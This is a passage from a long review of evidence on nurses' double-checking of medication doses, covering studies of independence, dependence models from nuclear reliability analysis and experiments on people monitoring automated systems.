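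Nurses who check together or defer to the first checker may believe they are checking. Alsulami asked the Derby nurses which parts of the double check received the least attention. About half answered, and all of them said no part received less attention than the others. The rates he had observed for the different parts ranged from 30% to 99%.

Some of the nurses may not have known what the policy required. Of the 48 who replied, 40 said they knew exactly what a double check involved, but 26 said they had never been trained in it. Alsulami reports that 35 wrote a definition and only one matched the policy. Clear instructions alone may not be enough, since the Sydney nurses had a flow chart.

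The patient's record gives nurses little reason to change how they check. In Derby, both nurses signed for 99% of the doses, including most of those for which Alsulami saw no separate calculation.

### Different habits need different remedies

Checking together, deferring to the first checker and signing without looking can all produce the same two signatures. The table lists what might help with each. Zhao and colleagues found no study that compared these remedies, so they are based on how each habit works.

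| Habit | Example | What might help | What probably would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking together | The first nurse says "340 mg in 3.4 mL" as she shows the syringe | The second nurse writes down her own figure before they talk | A reminder to get a second signature |
| Deferring | The second nurse gets 240 mg but assumes that her senior is right | A pharmacist settles every disagreement | Separate calculation alone |
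| Signing without looking | The second nurse signs for several doses at the end of a busy round | Fewer mandatory checks; a nurse with time to do them | More teaching about calculation |

Even when two nurses calculate a dose separately, the second may defer to the first. If a junior nurse correctly calculates 240 mg and her senior says 340 mg, the difference reveals the error, but the child is safe only if the junior nurse speaks up. She may instead decide she has made a mistake and redo the sum until she gets 340 mg.

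Patient Safety Solutions suggests that separating the two checks in place and time could, in theory, keep the second checker from knowing who did the first. It concedes that so few staff are on duty at one time that nurses could usually guess who it was.

Zhao and colleagues propose electronic systems in which each nurse enters her own calculation and the software flags any difference. This would be a better record than a signature, because the second nurse would have to produce a number. She could still copy her colleague's number, so the software would need to hide it until she had entered her own.

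### What hospitals have tried

Four of the 14 studies in Zhao's review evaluated attempts to improve double-checking. Subramanyam and colleagues came closest to succeeding, in the imaging department of an American children's hospital. Hospodar studied insulin checks on two American rehabilitation units, Raja Lope and colleagues studied a neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia, and Fang and colleagues studied a 3,200-bed hospital in China.

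| Setting | What changed | Before | After | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rehabilitation units | Stickers for the second nurse to sign, teaching, posters | 35% | 72% | Documented second checks of insulin |
| Malaysian neonatal unit | Feedback, lectures, posters, written procedure | 79% | 5% | Second checks of the calculation, seen by covert observers |
| American imaging department | Meetings, reminders, regular feedback, a check built into the pause before each procedure | 0% | 90% | Two-person checks of infusion pump settings |
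| Chinese hospital | Compulsory independent checks, barcode tracking, audits | Not reported | 100% | Nursing records and inspections |

Zhao and colleagues report that education with reminders, regular feedback and barcode-supported audits improved adherence, though they call the evaluations limited and inconsistent. None of the four studies had a comparison group, and none reported whether the second checker already knew the first checker's answer. They measured only whether a second check took place or was recorded, so they can't show whether any of these methods makes checks more independent.

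Hospodar's stickers gave nurses a place to put the second signature, and the audit counted second signatures. The number of signatures did increase, but nurses could have added them without checking any differently. The audit took place about four weeks after the stickers arrived, when the posters were still new.

In the Malaysian unit, second checks of the calculation fell from 149 of 188 doses to 8 of 169. Raja Lope and colleagues attributed this to difficulty finding a second nurse and reluctance to interrupt colleagues, neither of which lectures can fix. But a drop this large in one year suggests that something else also changed, perhaps staffing or the way observers scored the step.

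The Chinese result is the least informative. Fang and colleagues gave no earlier figure for comparison and relied partly on nursing records.

Subramanyam and colleagues used 24 rounds of small changes and made the check part of a pause that staff already took before each procedure. The second checkers found four programming errors before the drug reached a child, and most cases started on time. Only this study, of the four, has direct evidence that a second check stopped mistakes. It did not report the number of cases, so the rate of errors found per check is unknown, and the first person might have noticed some of the four errors anyway.

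### The case for checking together

Independent checks stop nurses from talking to each other when a conversation might be useful. A colleague who gives a drug every day may hear the first nurse's figure and say that it sounds high. Explaining a calculation aloud can also help a nurse notice her own mistake.

A colleague may know things that are missing from the chart. On the English wards, nurses looked after one another's patients during breaks. A nurse who had covered for an hour might remember that a parent had already given the child's usual medicine. Sutherland saw parents keep giving these medicines until someone told them to stop.

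Nurses can also learn when they talk about a check. The less experienced Dutch nurses tended to ask for a check before they began preparing a medicine, which is closer to asking for advice. None of the Derby nurses chose learning about medicines as their most important reason for double-checking, though people can learn from a conversation they started for another reason.

Nearly all of the optional checks in Sydney were primed, and they are weak evidence for this view. No study in Zhao's review counted the errors that nurses caught by talking.

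Nurses could get much of the benefit of both methods if each calculated the dose and wrote it down before they compared answers and discussed anything odd. This takes longer than either method alone, so it is realistic only for a limited number of medicines.

### Which drugs should need two nurses

Armitage concluded that double-checking should be selective, and Zhao and colleagues want hospitals to require it mainly in higher-risk situations, such as high-alert drugs and doses for children. Sutherland and colleagues go further, calling a culture of independent second checks impossible to deliver in current conditions.

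The main argument for a shorter list is the time that double checks take. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, found only one randomised trial on real wards. It recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. At the 17 hours per 1,000 doses mentioned earlier, preventing each error took about 20 hours of nursing time. The true figure is probably much lower, because observers elsewhere find far more than 3 errors per 1,000 doses, so the trial must have missed many. Even so, a hospital with a shorter list could spend the hours it saved on its most dangerous drugs.

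None of the four improvement studies tested whether nurses check more carefully when they have fewer checks to do. A hospital that required fewer double checks might save time, but its nurses might still agree with the first checker without checking carefully.

There is also no agreement about what belongs on the list. *Identifying barriers and enablers for a robust independent second check of medication* notes that policy varies across the English health service, and that many organisations require checks for controlled drugs and for medicines given into a vein or under the skin. Risk also depends on the patient and the calculation. A misplaced decimal point can give a baby ten times the intended dose of paracetamol, a drug many people consider safe.

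Many nurses also oppose shortening the list of medicines that need a double check. Half of the 48 Derby respondents thought every medicine should have one, while 18 would allow a single check for certain medicines, such as paracetamol and vitamins. At one of Sutherland's hospitals, a nurse responsible for medicines safety had asked the children's service whether it wanted to stop requiring two nurses for oral medicines. She said the service refused at once, although the second nurse was not a legal requirement.

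A recent survey seems to support them. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues (2026) asked 117 Italian neonatal units whether a second person checked drugs during preparation and how many medication errors the unit had in 2020. Of these, 89 replied.

| Second check during preparation | Units | Units reporting five or more errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs | 30 | 8 (27%) |
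| High-alert drugs only | 35 | 24 (69%) |
| None | 24 | 9 (38%) |

The odds of reporting five or more errors were six times as high in units that checked only high-alert drugs as in units that checked everything (95% confidence interval 2.11 to 18.6). At first glance, checking only high-alert drugs lets more errors through.

Units with no second check reported fewer errors than units that double-checked only dangerous drugs. If these figures measured safety, double-checking dangerous drugs would be worse than double-checking nothing, which is hard to believe.

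The figures probably reflect how units report errors more than how many they make. Units with electronic error reporting had 4.75 times the odds of being in the high-error group, and units that allowed anonymous reports had about three times the odds. Units in northern Italy had 14.5 times the odds of those in the south and islands. Massenzi and colleagues think such differences may reflect better detection and a more open reporting culture. They analysed each factor separately, so the selective units may be the ones that look harder for errors. Most units had no annual error report and estimated their number of errors two or three years later.

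Massenzi and colleagues interpret the result in two conflicting ways. In one passage of their discussion, they treat a high error count as a success and write that selective checking was more effective at detecting errors. In another, they treat it as a failure and write that the data seem to support more thorough checking. The survey is therefore weak evidence against selective checking, and hospitals that shorten their lists will need observers to count errors before and after the change.

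## What a second checker adds when errors are planted

Researchers who plant errors know how many the checkers faced, unlike observers on a ward. If they also randomly assign people to work with or without a second checker, they can estimate how much the second checker adds.

### A sepsis simulation with two planted errors

In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses look after a simulated adult patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while researchers watched. The two planted errors were a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug.

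The groups differed in the drug they had to give. Twenty-one pairs gave insulin, for which hospital policy required a double check, and all of them did one. The other 22 pairs gave midazolam, a sedative that one nurse could check alone, so the second nurse did not have to check anything.

| Planted error | Found by single-check group | Found by double-check group | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
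|---|---|---|---|
| Dose wrong for the patient's weight | 9% (2 of 22 pairs) | 33% (7 of 21 pairs) | 5.0 (0.90 to 27.74) |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0 to 408.5) |

The 100% detection rate for the wrong vial probably comes from only 11 of the 21 double-check pairs. If all 21 had found the vial, along with 12 of the 22 single-check pairs, the odds ratio would be about 36, using the usual method of adding a half to every count when one of them is zero. Counts of 11 out of 11 double-check pairs and 7 out of 13 single-check pairs reproduce the published odds ratio and its confidence interval. Perhaps the other pairs never got as far as picking up the wrong vial.

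The small numbers may explain why reviewers describe the results differently. Koyama and colleagues, whose review of double-checking includes the trial, treat it as finding no significant association. ISMP calls the double check significantly better at detecting the wrong vial. The confidence interval for the wrong vial just reaches 1, but it comes from an approximation that works poorly with so few pairs. An exact test on the reconstructed counts gives a p-value of about 0.02. The same test gives about 0.07 for the wrong dose, which is weaker evidence.

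A more serious problem is that the two groups handled different drugs. Koyama and colleagues point out that nurses may be more likely to double-check insulin whatever the policy. The results give some support to this. If the second nurse had been as good as the nurses in the single-check group and fully independent of her colleague, pairs would have found the wrong dose 17% of the time and the wrong vial 79% of the time. They found them 33% and 100% of the time. Each gap could arise by chance about one time in 15, but it is hard to see how a second nurse alone could add more than an independent checker would. Insulin's dangerous reputation may have made both nurses more careful, or the wrong insulin vial may have been easier to spot.

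### Why most pairs missed the wrong dose

Fourteen of the 21 double-checking pairs missed the wrong dose. Pfeiffer and colleagues note that this error was in the prescription. In the earlier example, the equivalent would be the doctor ordering 340 mg for the 16 kg child. The syringe would match the order, so two nurses who compared them separately would both find no discrepancy. To catch the error, a nurse had to work out the dose from the patient's weight, or sense that it was too high or too low, and then doubt the doctor's order.

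The wrong vial was much easier to find because its label did not match the order. The two results therefore concern different abilities. A second nurse who carefully compares the label with the order can make a wrong vial much less likely to get through and still do little to catch a faulty order.

Noticing the error was also not always enough. ISMP describes cases in which a more experienced second nurse talked the first nurse out of acting on a suspected error. If the first nurse had been working alone, she might have called the doctor.

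The instructions a second nurse receives can matter more than having a second nurse. In a 2010 simulation by White and colleagues, listed by ISMP, researchers planted wrong-patient errors for second nurses to find with a checklist. The nurses found 15% of these errors when the checklist did not prompt them to verify the patient's identifiers and 80% when it did. This 65-percentage-point gain is larger than either gain in the sepsis simulation, and it required no extra staff. However, a prompt helps only with errors that someone has anticipated. A prompt to recalculate the dose from the patient's weight might have helped the sepsis nurses too, but Douglass and colleagues did not test one.

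### Eighty-six pairs and a dose of morphine

Every double-check pair in the sepsis simulation did the check, but most pairs in *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025) did very little of it. The opioid study took place in the geriatric department of Lausanne University Hospital, which requires an independent double check for opioids. Nurses worked with other nurses or healthcare assistants, and doctors worked with doctors.

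Each pair had to give morphine to a fictitious man recovering from a hip replacement. The order was for 3 mg by mouth, equal to 0.3 mL of a 10 mg/mL solution. The cabinet held only a 1 mg/mL oral solution and a 10 mg/mL injectable solution. A pair who drew up 0.3 mL of the oral solution would have given 0.3 mg instead of 3 mg. The opened bottle was also past its shelf life, the patient's record listed an opioid allergy, and the details on his wristband differed slightly from those in the record. The researchers based these errors on incidents that the department's staff had reported.

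Once a pair had prepared the dose, two assessors scored the double check on seven items. The median pair completed one item, and the median pair of doctors completed none. Dose was the most common item, checked by 48% of pairs, while 30% checked the drug, 24% the patient's identity, 12% the time and 9% the route. Only 29% looked at the original prescription and the drug itself, and the second person could hardly check independently without doing so.

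These scores may understate how much the participants checked. Only 24% of pairs confirmed the patient's identity during the double check, but 60% noticed that the wristband did not match, so many must have noticed while preparing the dose. Some may have seen no reason to check it again. The scoring also mixed independent checks with primed ones. The assessors gave credit for checking each item independently, but also for speaking clearly and aloud, and a nurse who reads out "3 mg" primes her colleague.

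The study had no single-check group, so it can't show what the second person added. Pairs found each of the four errors between 55% and 63% of the time. If the two people were equally good and independent, one person alone would have found each error 33% to 39% of the time. If the second always missed what the first missed, one person alone would have done as well as the pair.

Doctors found the allergy in 75% of their sessions, compared with 47% for nurses and healthcare assistants, who did better at finding the expired drug (69% versus 46%). People with different training may miss different things, so a doctor and a nurse may be less likely than two nurses to miss the same error. No pair in the study combined a doctor with a nurse, so the study did not test this.

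### What the systematic review found

Koyama and colleagues looked for every study that measured how well double checks work or how often nurses do them. They narrowed 983 articles to 13 studies, of which only seven compared errors with and without double checks. None measured harm to patients. They concluded that hospital studies offer "little compelling evidence" that double checks significantly reduce errors when nurses give medicines.

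The sepsis simulation is one of the seven. The table shows the other six.

| Setting | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Australian geriatric wards, 1992, randomised (129,234 doses) | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks, 2.98 with single checks | Some errors came only from incident reports |
| American hospital, 2016, randomised (5,238 insulin injections) | Odds ratio 0.72, or 0.85 (0.59 to 1.21) after allowing for doses given by the same nurse | Staff reported their own errors in the double-check group; researchers used records in the other |
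| Finnish wards, 2015 (1,058 doses) | Odds ratio 0.44 (0.27 to 0.72) | Not randomised |
| 12 rural American hospitals, 2016 (6,497 doses) | 9 of 10 errors reached patients with double checks, 16 of 23 with single checks | Very few errors |
| Australian hospital, 2002 | 4 errors in seven months of double checks, 5 in seven months of single checks | Very few errors, all from incident reports |
| American children's imaging department, 2016 (1,473 infusions) | Intercepted errors fell from 4 to 1 a month | Very few errors, all self-reported |

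In the American insulin trial, the apparent benefit of double checks depended on the analysis. At first the double-check group seemed to have clearly fewer errors. But some nurses gave many of the injections, and a careful nurse with many patients can make a whole group look good. After adjustment for this, the interval included the possibility of no effect. The method of counting errors also favoured double checks, because staff under-report their own mistakes.

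The Finnish study has the strongest result of the six, and Koyama and colleagues rated it good quality because trained observers recorded the errors. However, Westbrook and colleagues say it did not define a double check, while ISMP says its checks were independent. If the nurses decided when to skip the second check, the single-checked doses may have been the ones they gave in a hurry.

ISMP's reply to the review overstated the evidence by saying that all seven studies had found fewer errors with double checks. In the review's figures, a larger share of errors got through with double checks than with single checks in the rural hospitals, and single and double checks differed by only one error in the 2002 comparison. ISMP also disputed the claim that double checks are ineffective, which Koyama and colleagues had not made. They had found too little good evidence to decide whether double checks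 work, and they suggested that double checks might fail in practice because nurses rarely do them properly.

The two sides disagree more about harm. Koyama and colleagues note that only about 1% to 4% of errors in giving medicines injure anyone, so even a large reduction in errors might prevent few injuries. ISMP answers that the proportion is much higher for the few drugs and tasks it wants double-checked. This argument is reasonable but largely untested, because most of the studies did not single out those drugs.

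Later publications have not settled the matter. Zhao and colleagues write that a systematic review and "a more recent analysis" both found insufficient evidence, but they cite the same review, by Koyama and colleagues, for both. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller (2024) studied a children's intensive care unit that dropped most of its mandatory double checks without a rise in errors. However, the unit kept them for intravenous feeding and for chemotherapy, which ISMP counts among the treatments most likely to do serious harm.

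### Putting numbers on dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of accidents at nuclear power plants can't just multiply miss rates either, because one operator's mistake can make another's more likely. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) is a draft manual for such estimates. The final 1983 version has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula.

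Suppose each checker, working alone, misses an error with probability N. The table shows the result when N is 0.1 and what happens to 1,000 wrong doses, of which the first checker misses 100.

| Dependence | Probability that the second checker misses what the first missed | Value when N = 0.1 | Both miss | Wrong doses the second checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 10% | 1.0% | 90 |
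| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% | 86 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% | 77 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 55% | 5.5% | 45 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% | 0 |

All five formulas have the same form:

P(second misses, given that the first missed) = d + (1 − d) × N,

where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. In other words, the second checker is bound to repeat the first one's miss in a fraction d of cases and behaves as if she were alone in the rest. At high dependence, d is one half, so she can never catch more than half of what the first checker missed, however skilled she is.

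Dependence matters even more when the checkers are good. When each misses 1% of errors, the predicted share that both miss is 1 in 10,000 if their misses are independent and about 1 in 200 under high dependence, which is 50 times as many. When each misses 10%, high dependence raises the predicted share by a factor of only 5.5.

The levels come from expert judgement, not from measurements in hospitals. Yang and Park, two engineers in South Korea, write that Swain and Guttmann assigned the values without a documented technical basis. In their handbook, Swain and Guttmann recommended revising the values as data became available, but engineers still use the equations unchanged. An analyst also has to judge which level applies in each case. The equations help show how much depends on the assumption of independence, but they can't predict how many errors a particular ward will miss.

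Planted errors allow a rough comparison with the dependence levels. In the 2026 simulation by Westbrook's group, single checks missed 33.7% of planted errors and independent double checks missed 22.3%. If the first nurse in a pair did as well as a nurse checking alone, the second missed 66% of the errors the first had missed. With N at 33.7%, the formula for high dependence gives 67%, and independence would give 34%. By this estimate, dependence between the nurses was about high, even though the checks were designed to be independent. The first nurse may have done worse than a nurse alone, though, in which case the second nurse was less dependent than this suggests.

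Part of the dependence may come from some errors being harder to find than others. If nobody misses the easier half of the wrong doses, and each nurse independently misses one in five of the harder half, then each nurse misses 10% overall. Both miss 4% of the harder half, which is 2% of all the wrong doses and twice the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Giving the second nurse different information, such as a fresh weight for the child, might reduce this kind of dependence.

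### When the first checker relaxes

The table leaves out social loafing by the first nurse, although experiments with pairs have found signs of it. Suppose a nurse checking alone misses 100 of 1,000 wrong doses, but relaxes and misses 200 when a colleague will check after her. The colleague would miss 10% on her own, but at high dependence she misses 55% of the 200. As a result, 110 wrong doses reach patients, 10 more than with one nurse checking alone.

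The number of errors a second checker catches can't show whether the check helps, because some of those errors wouldn't have occurred without a second checker. A hospital that audited this second check would find that it had caught 90 errors, and might mistake that for proof that it works.

The pair does worse than one careful nurse if the first nurse misses more than about 18% of errors at high dependence, 44% at moderate dependence, or 69% at low dependence. At complete dependence, any relaxation by the first nurse makes the pair worse than one careful nurse. If the second nurse is independent, the pair can't do worse, because she would catch 90% of errors even if her colleague did not check at all.

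However, the example assumes that the second nurse is just as likely to miss the 100 extra errors as the original 100. That depends on why the two nurses tend to miss the same errors. If the original 100 got through because they were hard to find, the extra ones should be easier, since the first nurse would normally have caught them. The second nurse might miss 55 of the hard ones and only 10 of the others, so 65 would reach patients, still fewer than with one careful nurse. But if she misses errors because the first nurse has told her what to expect, she is likely to accept the careless mistakes along with the difficult ones, and is equally likely to miss any of the 200. A primed check is therefore the most likely to do worse than a single check.

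The formulas also assume that an error the first nurse finds stays found, though a nurse can be talked out of a correct suspicion, as happened in the sepsis simulation. Suppose a careful first nurse catches 900 of the 1,000 wrong doses, but her colleague persuades her to give one in 20 of those (an invented figure). That would put 45 wrong doses back on their way to patients, the same number that a highly dependent second nurse catches.

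## Pairs of people checking an automated system

A nurse who expects a colleague to check after her may take less care. Someone checking a machine's work has a similar reason to relax, because the machine has already done the job and is usually right. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists have tested whether adding a second person reduces this bias, or whether two people checking a machine together each leave some of the work to the other.

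### A co-pilot and a faulty flight aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes two experiments in which students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. When a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. An automated aid announced these events and named the button. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

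In the first experiment, 80 students worked alone, half of them with the aid. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. Still, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (89 of 100, compared with 84).

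The second experiment tested whether a partner would help. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs of a pilot and a co-pilot. Both had to watch the gauges and map, but only the pilot pressed buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to do. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and crew size made no significant difference to either number.

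If a person alone misses 1.85 events out of six, or 31%, two independent people should both miss about 10%, or 0.6 events. With 48 crews of each size, Skitka would almost certainly have detected a drop from 1.85 to 0.6, but could have missed a smaller benefit, because a difference of less than about 0.7 events would not have been statistically significant. The result is good evidence that the co-pilots were not independent checkers, but weaker evidence that they added nothing. A co-pilot busy with multiplication may have been a poor second checker for reasons unrelated to automation. A co-pilot who noticed an event also had to tell the pilot in time.

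Training had a clearer effect than having a partner. Crews who learned beforehand about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for crews told only that they could verify the aid. Crews ordered to verify every instruction followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement, and showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not help either. No form of training reduced the number of missed events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the crew experiment in a journal in 2000.

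NASA ran a parallel simulation in which two-person crews of professional pilots also made these errors. No pilots flew alone, so the simulation can't show what the second pilot contributed. It is probably the study that Mosier, Skitka and others published in 2001, which later researchers have cited as evidence that teams did no better than individuals.

### Sharing the checks in a simulated chemical plant

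Skitka counted the errors that crews made but did not record how much each person checked. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Technische Universität Berlin measured this with a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room. An automated system reports the state of a reaction chamber and its own planned actions, and the participant can click to see the raw data behind the report. The simulation records each click, so the researchers know which reports the participant verified.

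Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), summarise their group's 2007 and 2013 experiments. Participants who believed that a crewmate was monitoring the same system checked it less often and were more likely to miss its failures than those who believed they were alone. But participants working alone had checked almost everything, so a pair had little room to do better. The 2016 experiment was meant to compare pairs with individuals more fairly.

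Its 36 participants, all but one of them students, did three tasks at once for 48 minutes. They calculated orders for chemicals, changed the coolant in two vessels, and monitored the automated system through 144 reports. To verify a report fully, they had to open two sets of data. Those working in pairs sat at separate workstations divided by a movable wall, and the researchers told them that only the team's monitoring would count. The researchers later combined the partners' records and counted a report as checked if either partner had verified it fully.

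| Who checked | Reports fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 |
| One member of a pair | 84.6 |
| At least one member of a pair | 125.0 |
| Two independent people who each check as much as someone alone (calculated) | 137.0 |

Each member of a pair checked about 25% fewer reports than a person working alone. Together, the pair made about 50% more checks than one person but covered only 11% more reports, because the partners often verified the same ones. Their gain was about half that of two equally diligent people working independently.

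The figures in Cymek and colleagues' study do not show that social loafing can "fully compensate" for the benefit of a second person, as they conclude. The pairs covered more reports, and although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), a study this small could easily miss a real gain. The test also treats the data as 36 separate scores, which is impossible if some of the 36 participants shared a team score. Each pair's score was probably counted twice, which would make the result look more certain than it was.

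The pairs did best at the start, with a clear advantage over people working alone for about the first eight minutes. People working alone then checked more as they got used to the task, while members of pairs checked slightly less. Two-person checking might therefore look better in a short trial than it would after a month, though nobody in this experiment worked for longer than 48 minutes.

The automated system in the 2016 experiment never made a mistake, so the experiment measured checking, not error detection. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included system failures. In two experiments, people who shared the monitoring and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person.

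For a pair of independent checkers, a 25% loss is large enough to cancel the benefit only if people working alone are very good. Suppose a person alone finds a fraction s of the failures and each member of a pair finds 0.75s. If their misses are independent, together they find

1 − (1 − 0.75s)².

The loafing pair should find more failures than a person alone unless the person alone finds more than about 89% of them. If a person alone finds 60%, the pair should find 70%. If a person alone finds 95%, the pair should find 92%. So either the people working alone in 2018 found nearly all the failures, or partners tended to miss the same ones, or the pairs' advantage was too small for the experiments to detect.

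Adding more people could make checking worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan, who has written about guarding nuclear sites, in which each additional person reduces everyone's reliability by about 15%. If one person catches 90% of errors and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, two people together catch 94%, four catch 91% and five catch 83%. The 15% is an assumption, and the members of pairs studied in 2016 cut their checking by more than that.

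### Looking at the same boards with less attention

In the chemical plant study, people who loafed left data unopened. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had one person check after a robot. They found signs of a different problem, in which people looked at everything but noticed less.

The participants searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred, and the participants moved a small window over them to bring one area at a time into focus. The computer recorded how much of each board they uncovered and for how long. The 96 defects were spread equally over four blocks of 80 pictures.

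One group searched alone. The other received boards with defects marked in red. The researchers had prepared the marks in advance and made it look as if a robot arm had inspected the boards first. The marks were correct for the first three blocks, but in the last block 5 of 24 defects were unmarked.

Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board and spent similar amounts of time on it. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects, while those working after the robot found 3.30. The group averages imply that 22 people worked alone and missed 17 of 110 chances to find a defect (15%), and 20 worked after the robot and missed 34 of 100 (34%). On the handbook scale for nuclear plants, an increase from 15% to 34% would fall between moderate and high dependence.

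The evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.029 suggests. That value fits a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers registered their plan in advance and predicted this direction, so a one-sided test is defensible. They also excluded a participant in the robot group who found none of the five defects, and that exclusion made the effect look smaller.

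It is less clear that attention explains the difference. The statistical tests of area and time covered only the first three blocks, before the robot missed anything. The computer recorded the window's position but not where the participant was looking. People working alone had also spent three blocks finding defects themselves, while the others had seen only defects that were already marked, so those working alone may simply have become better at recognising them.

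Other research gives some support to the idea that people look without taking in what they see. *Lean back or lean in* cites an experiment by Manzey and others in which people opened the data that would have exposed an automated aid's mistake, missed the mistake, and did not know afterwards what the data had shown. In a study by Sarter and others, most pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not realise that the mode was wrong for the situation.

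The two effects call for different safeguards. A log of which records a checker opened would show that someone was skipping items, but not that someone was opening every record and taking in little of it. Planted errors can reveal both problems, because they test whether the checker finds them.

In the robot experiment, reduced attention had a small effect on the number of defects found. If participants left the correct marks alone, the robot and the person together found about 94 of the 96 defects (98%), compared with about 80% for people working alone. The robot group would have found about one more defect if participants had searched as carefully as people working alone.

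In an earlier experiment, Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls of set colours, alone or with a human or robot partner. People filled about as many bags and made about as many mistakes in every case, although they tended to say they had made less effort with the robot. This task may have left less room for loafing because people can see whether a bag is full, whereas someone searching for hidden defects does not know what they have missed.

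### Individual feedback

In the 2018 experiments, some people shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so the pair outperformed one person. This is the best evidence among these studies that a second checker can help monitor a machine. The two kinds of pair differed only in the feedback they expected, so having a partner was not enough by itself to cause loafing.

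Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found something similar in a routine error-checking task without the emphasis on automation. People who felt more accountable were more accurate and spent more time on the task. They suggest that a person's position among several checkers can strengthen or obscure this sense of accountability.

A rule that makes people accountable may not make them feel accountable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator with automation that sometimes failed. Making the pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. The pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Those pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, in which case feeling accountable did not cause the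 better checking.

Two signatures on a chart make both nurses formally accountable, but neither learns what she missed. Rechecking cervical smears comes closer to what the students in 2018 expected, because the laboratory can tell each screener which abnormal slides she called negative. To give people who check a machine the same feedback, an organisation would have to record each person's verdict separately and sometimes find out who was right.

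### Knowing that the first checker is good

People also check less carefully when they learn that the first checker rarely makes mistakes. *Lean back or lean in* summarises a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, and the second could see that the first was almost always right. Over time, the second person checked less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

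Checking less carefully after a reliable first checker is partly sensible. In the robot experiment, a participant who rechecked the robot's first 240 boards found nothing to add, because the robot had missed nothing. Rechecking became useful only in the last block, and the participant had no warning of the change. The better the first checker, the less often the second finds an error, so a highly accurate machine may get the least careful human check.

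Skitka's first experiment contains a hint that distrust protects people. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, with correlations of −0.35 for missed events and −0.44 for wrong instructions followed. The paper's text mistakenly reverses this result, saying that students who thought the aid was most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in its table are negative. Catching the aid's mistakes could also have caused the distrust, because a student who catches them will naturally estimate that the aid makes more.

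On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Although they underestimated it, they still missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce.

### Hiding the first answer

A second checker who doesn't know the first one's answer can't simply agree with it. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants also did better when they only had to match pieces of information than when they had to analyse them. Interruptions made no measurable difference. The experiment compared two kinds of double check, so it does not show how much either improved on one person,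 and it did not test automation bias.

The Berlin results show that separate workstations, which keep a first checker from influencing the second one's judgement, do not prevent loafing. Partners in the 2016 experiment could not see each other's screens and were told not to talk, so their checks were independent as hospital policies use the term. They still checked 25% fewer reports because they knew that someone else was also responsible.

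Hiding the answer is also harder when the first checker is a machine and its output is what people have to check. In the robot experiment, the red marks showed participants what the robot had found and implied that the rest of the board was sound. Participants could have searched each board before seeing the marks, but then they would have done all the work the robot was supposed to save them.

### From students to professionals

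Most of the people in these experiments were students with a few minutes' training. The robot study excluded a participant because he regularly worked with electronic parts. A professional may recognise an implausible result without opening any data, and may care more about missing an error that could hurt someone. Both would make professionals better second checkers than these students.

In other ways, laboratory experiments may understate the problem. People tend to try harder when they know researchers are recording them, and the experiments last an hour or two, not years. The automated systems also failed fairly often, on about 5% of items in the robot study and 6% in Skitka's. A checker whose machine fails once in 1,000 items would have much less reason to stay alert. The pilots in the NASA simulation had years of experience and still followed wrong instructions, so expertise does not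 remove automation bias.

The findings on how much people check probably apply to skilled work better than the detection rates do, because the reasons for loafing, such as a shared result and a reliable partner, exist in most workplaces. Detection depends far more on the task. In the chemical plant, one diligent person could verify any report with two clicks, so a second person could contribute only another look. Assessing a dose takes knowledge, and a colleague with different knowledge might notice something that the first pharmacist would miss regardless of effort.

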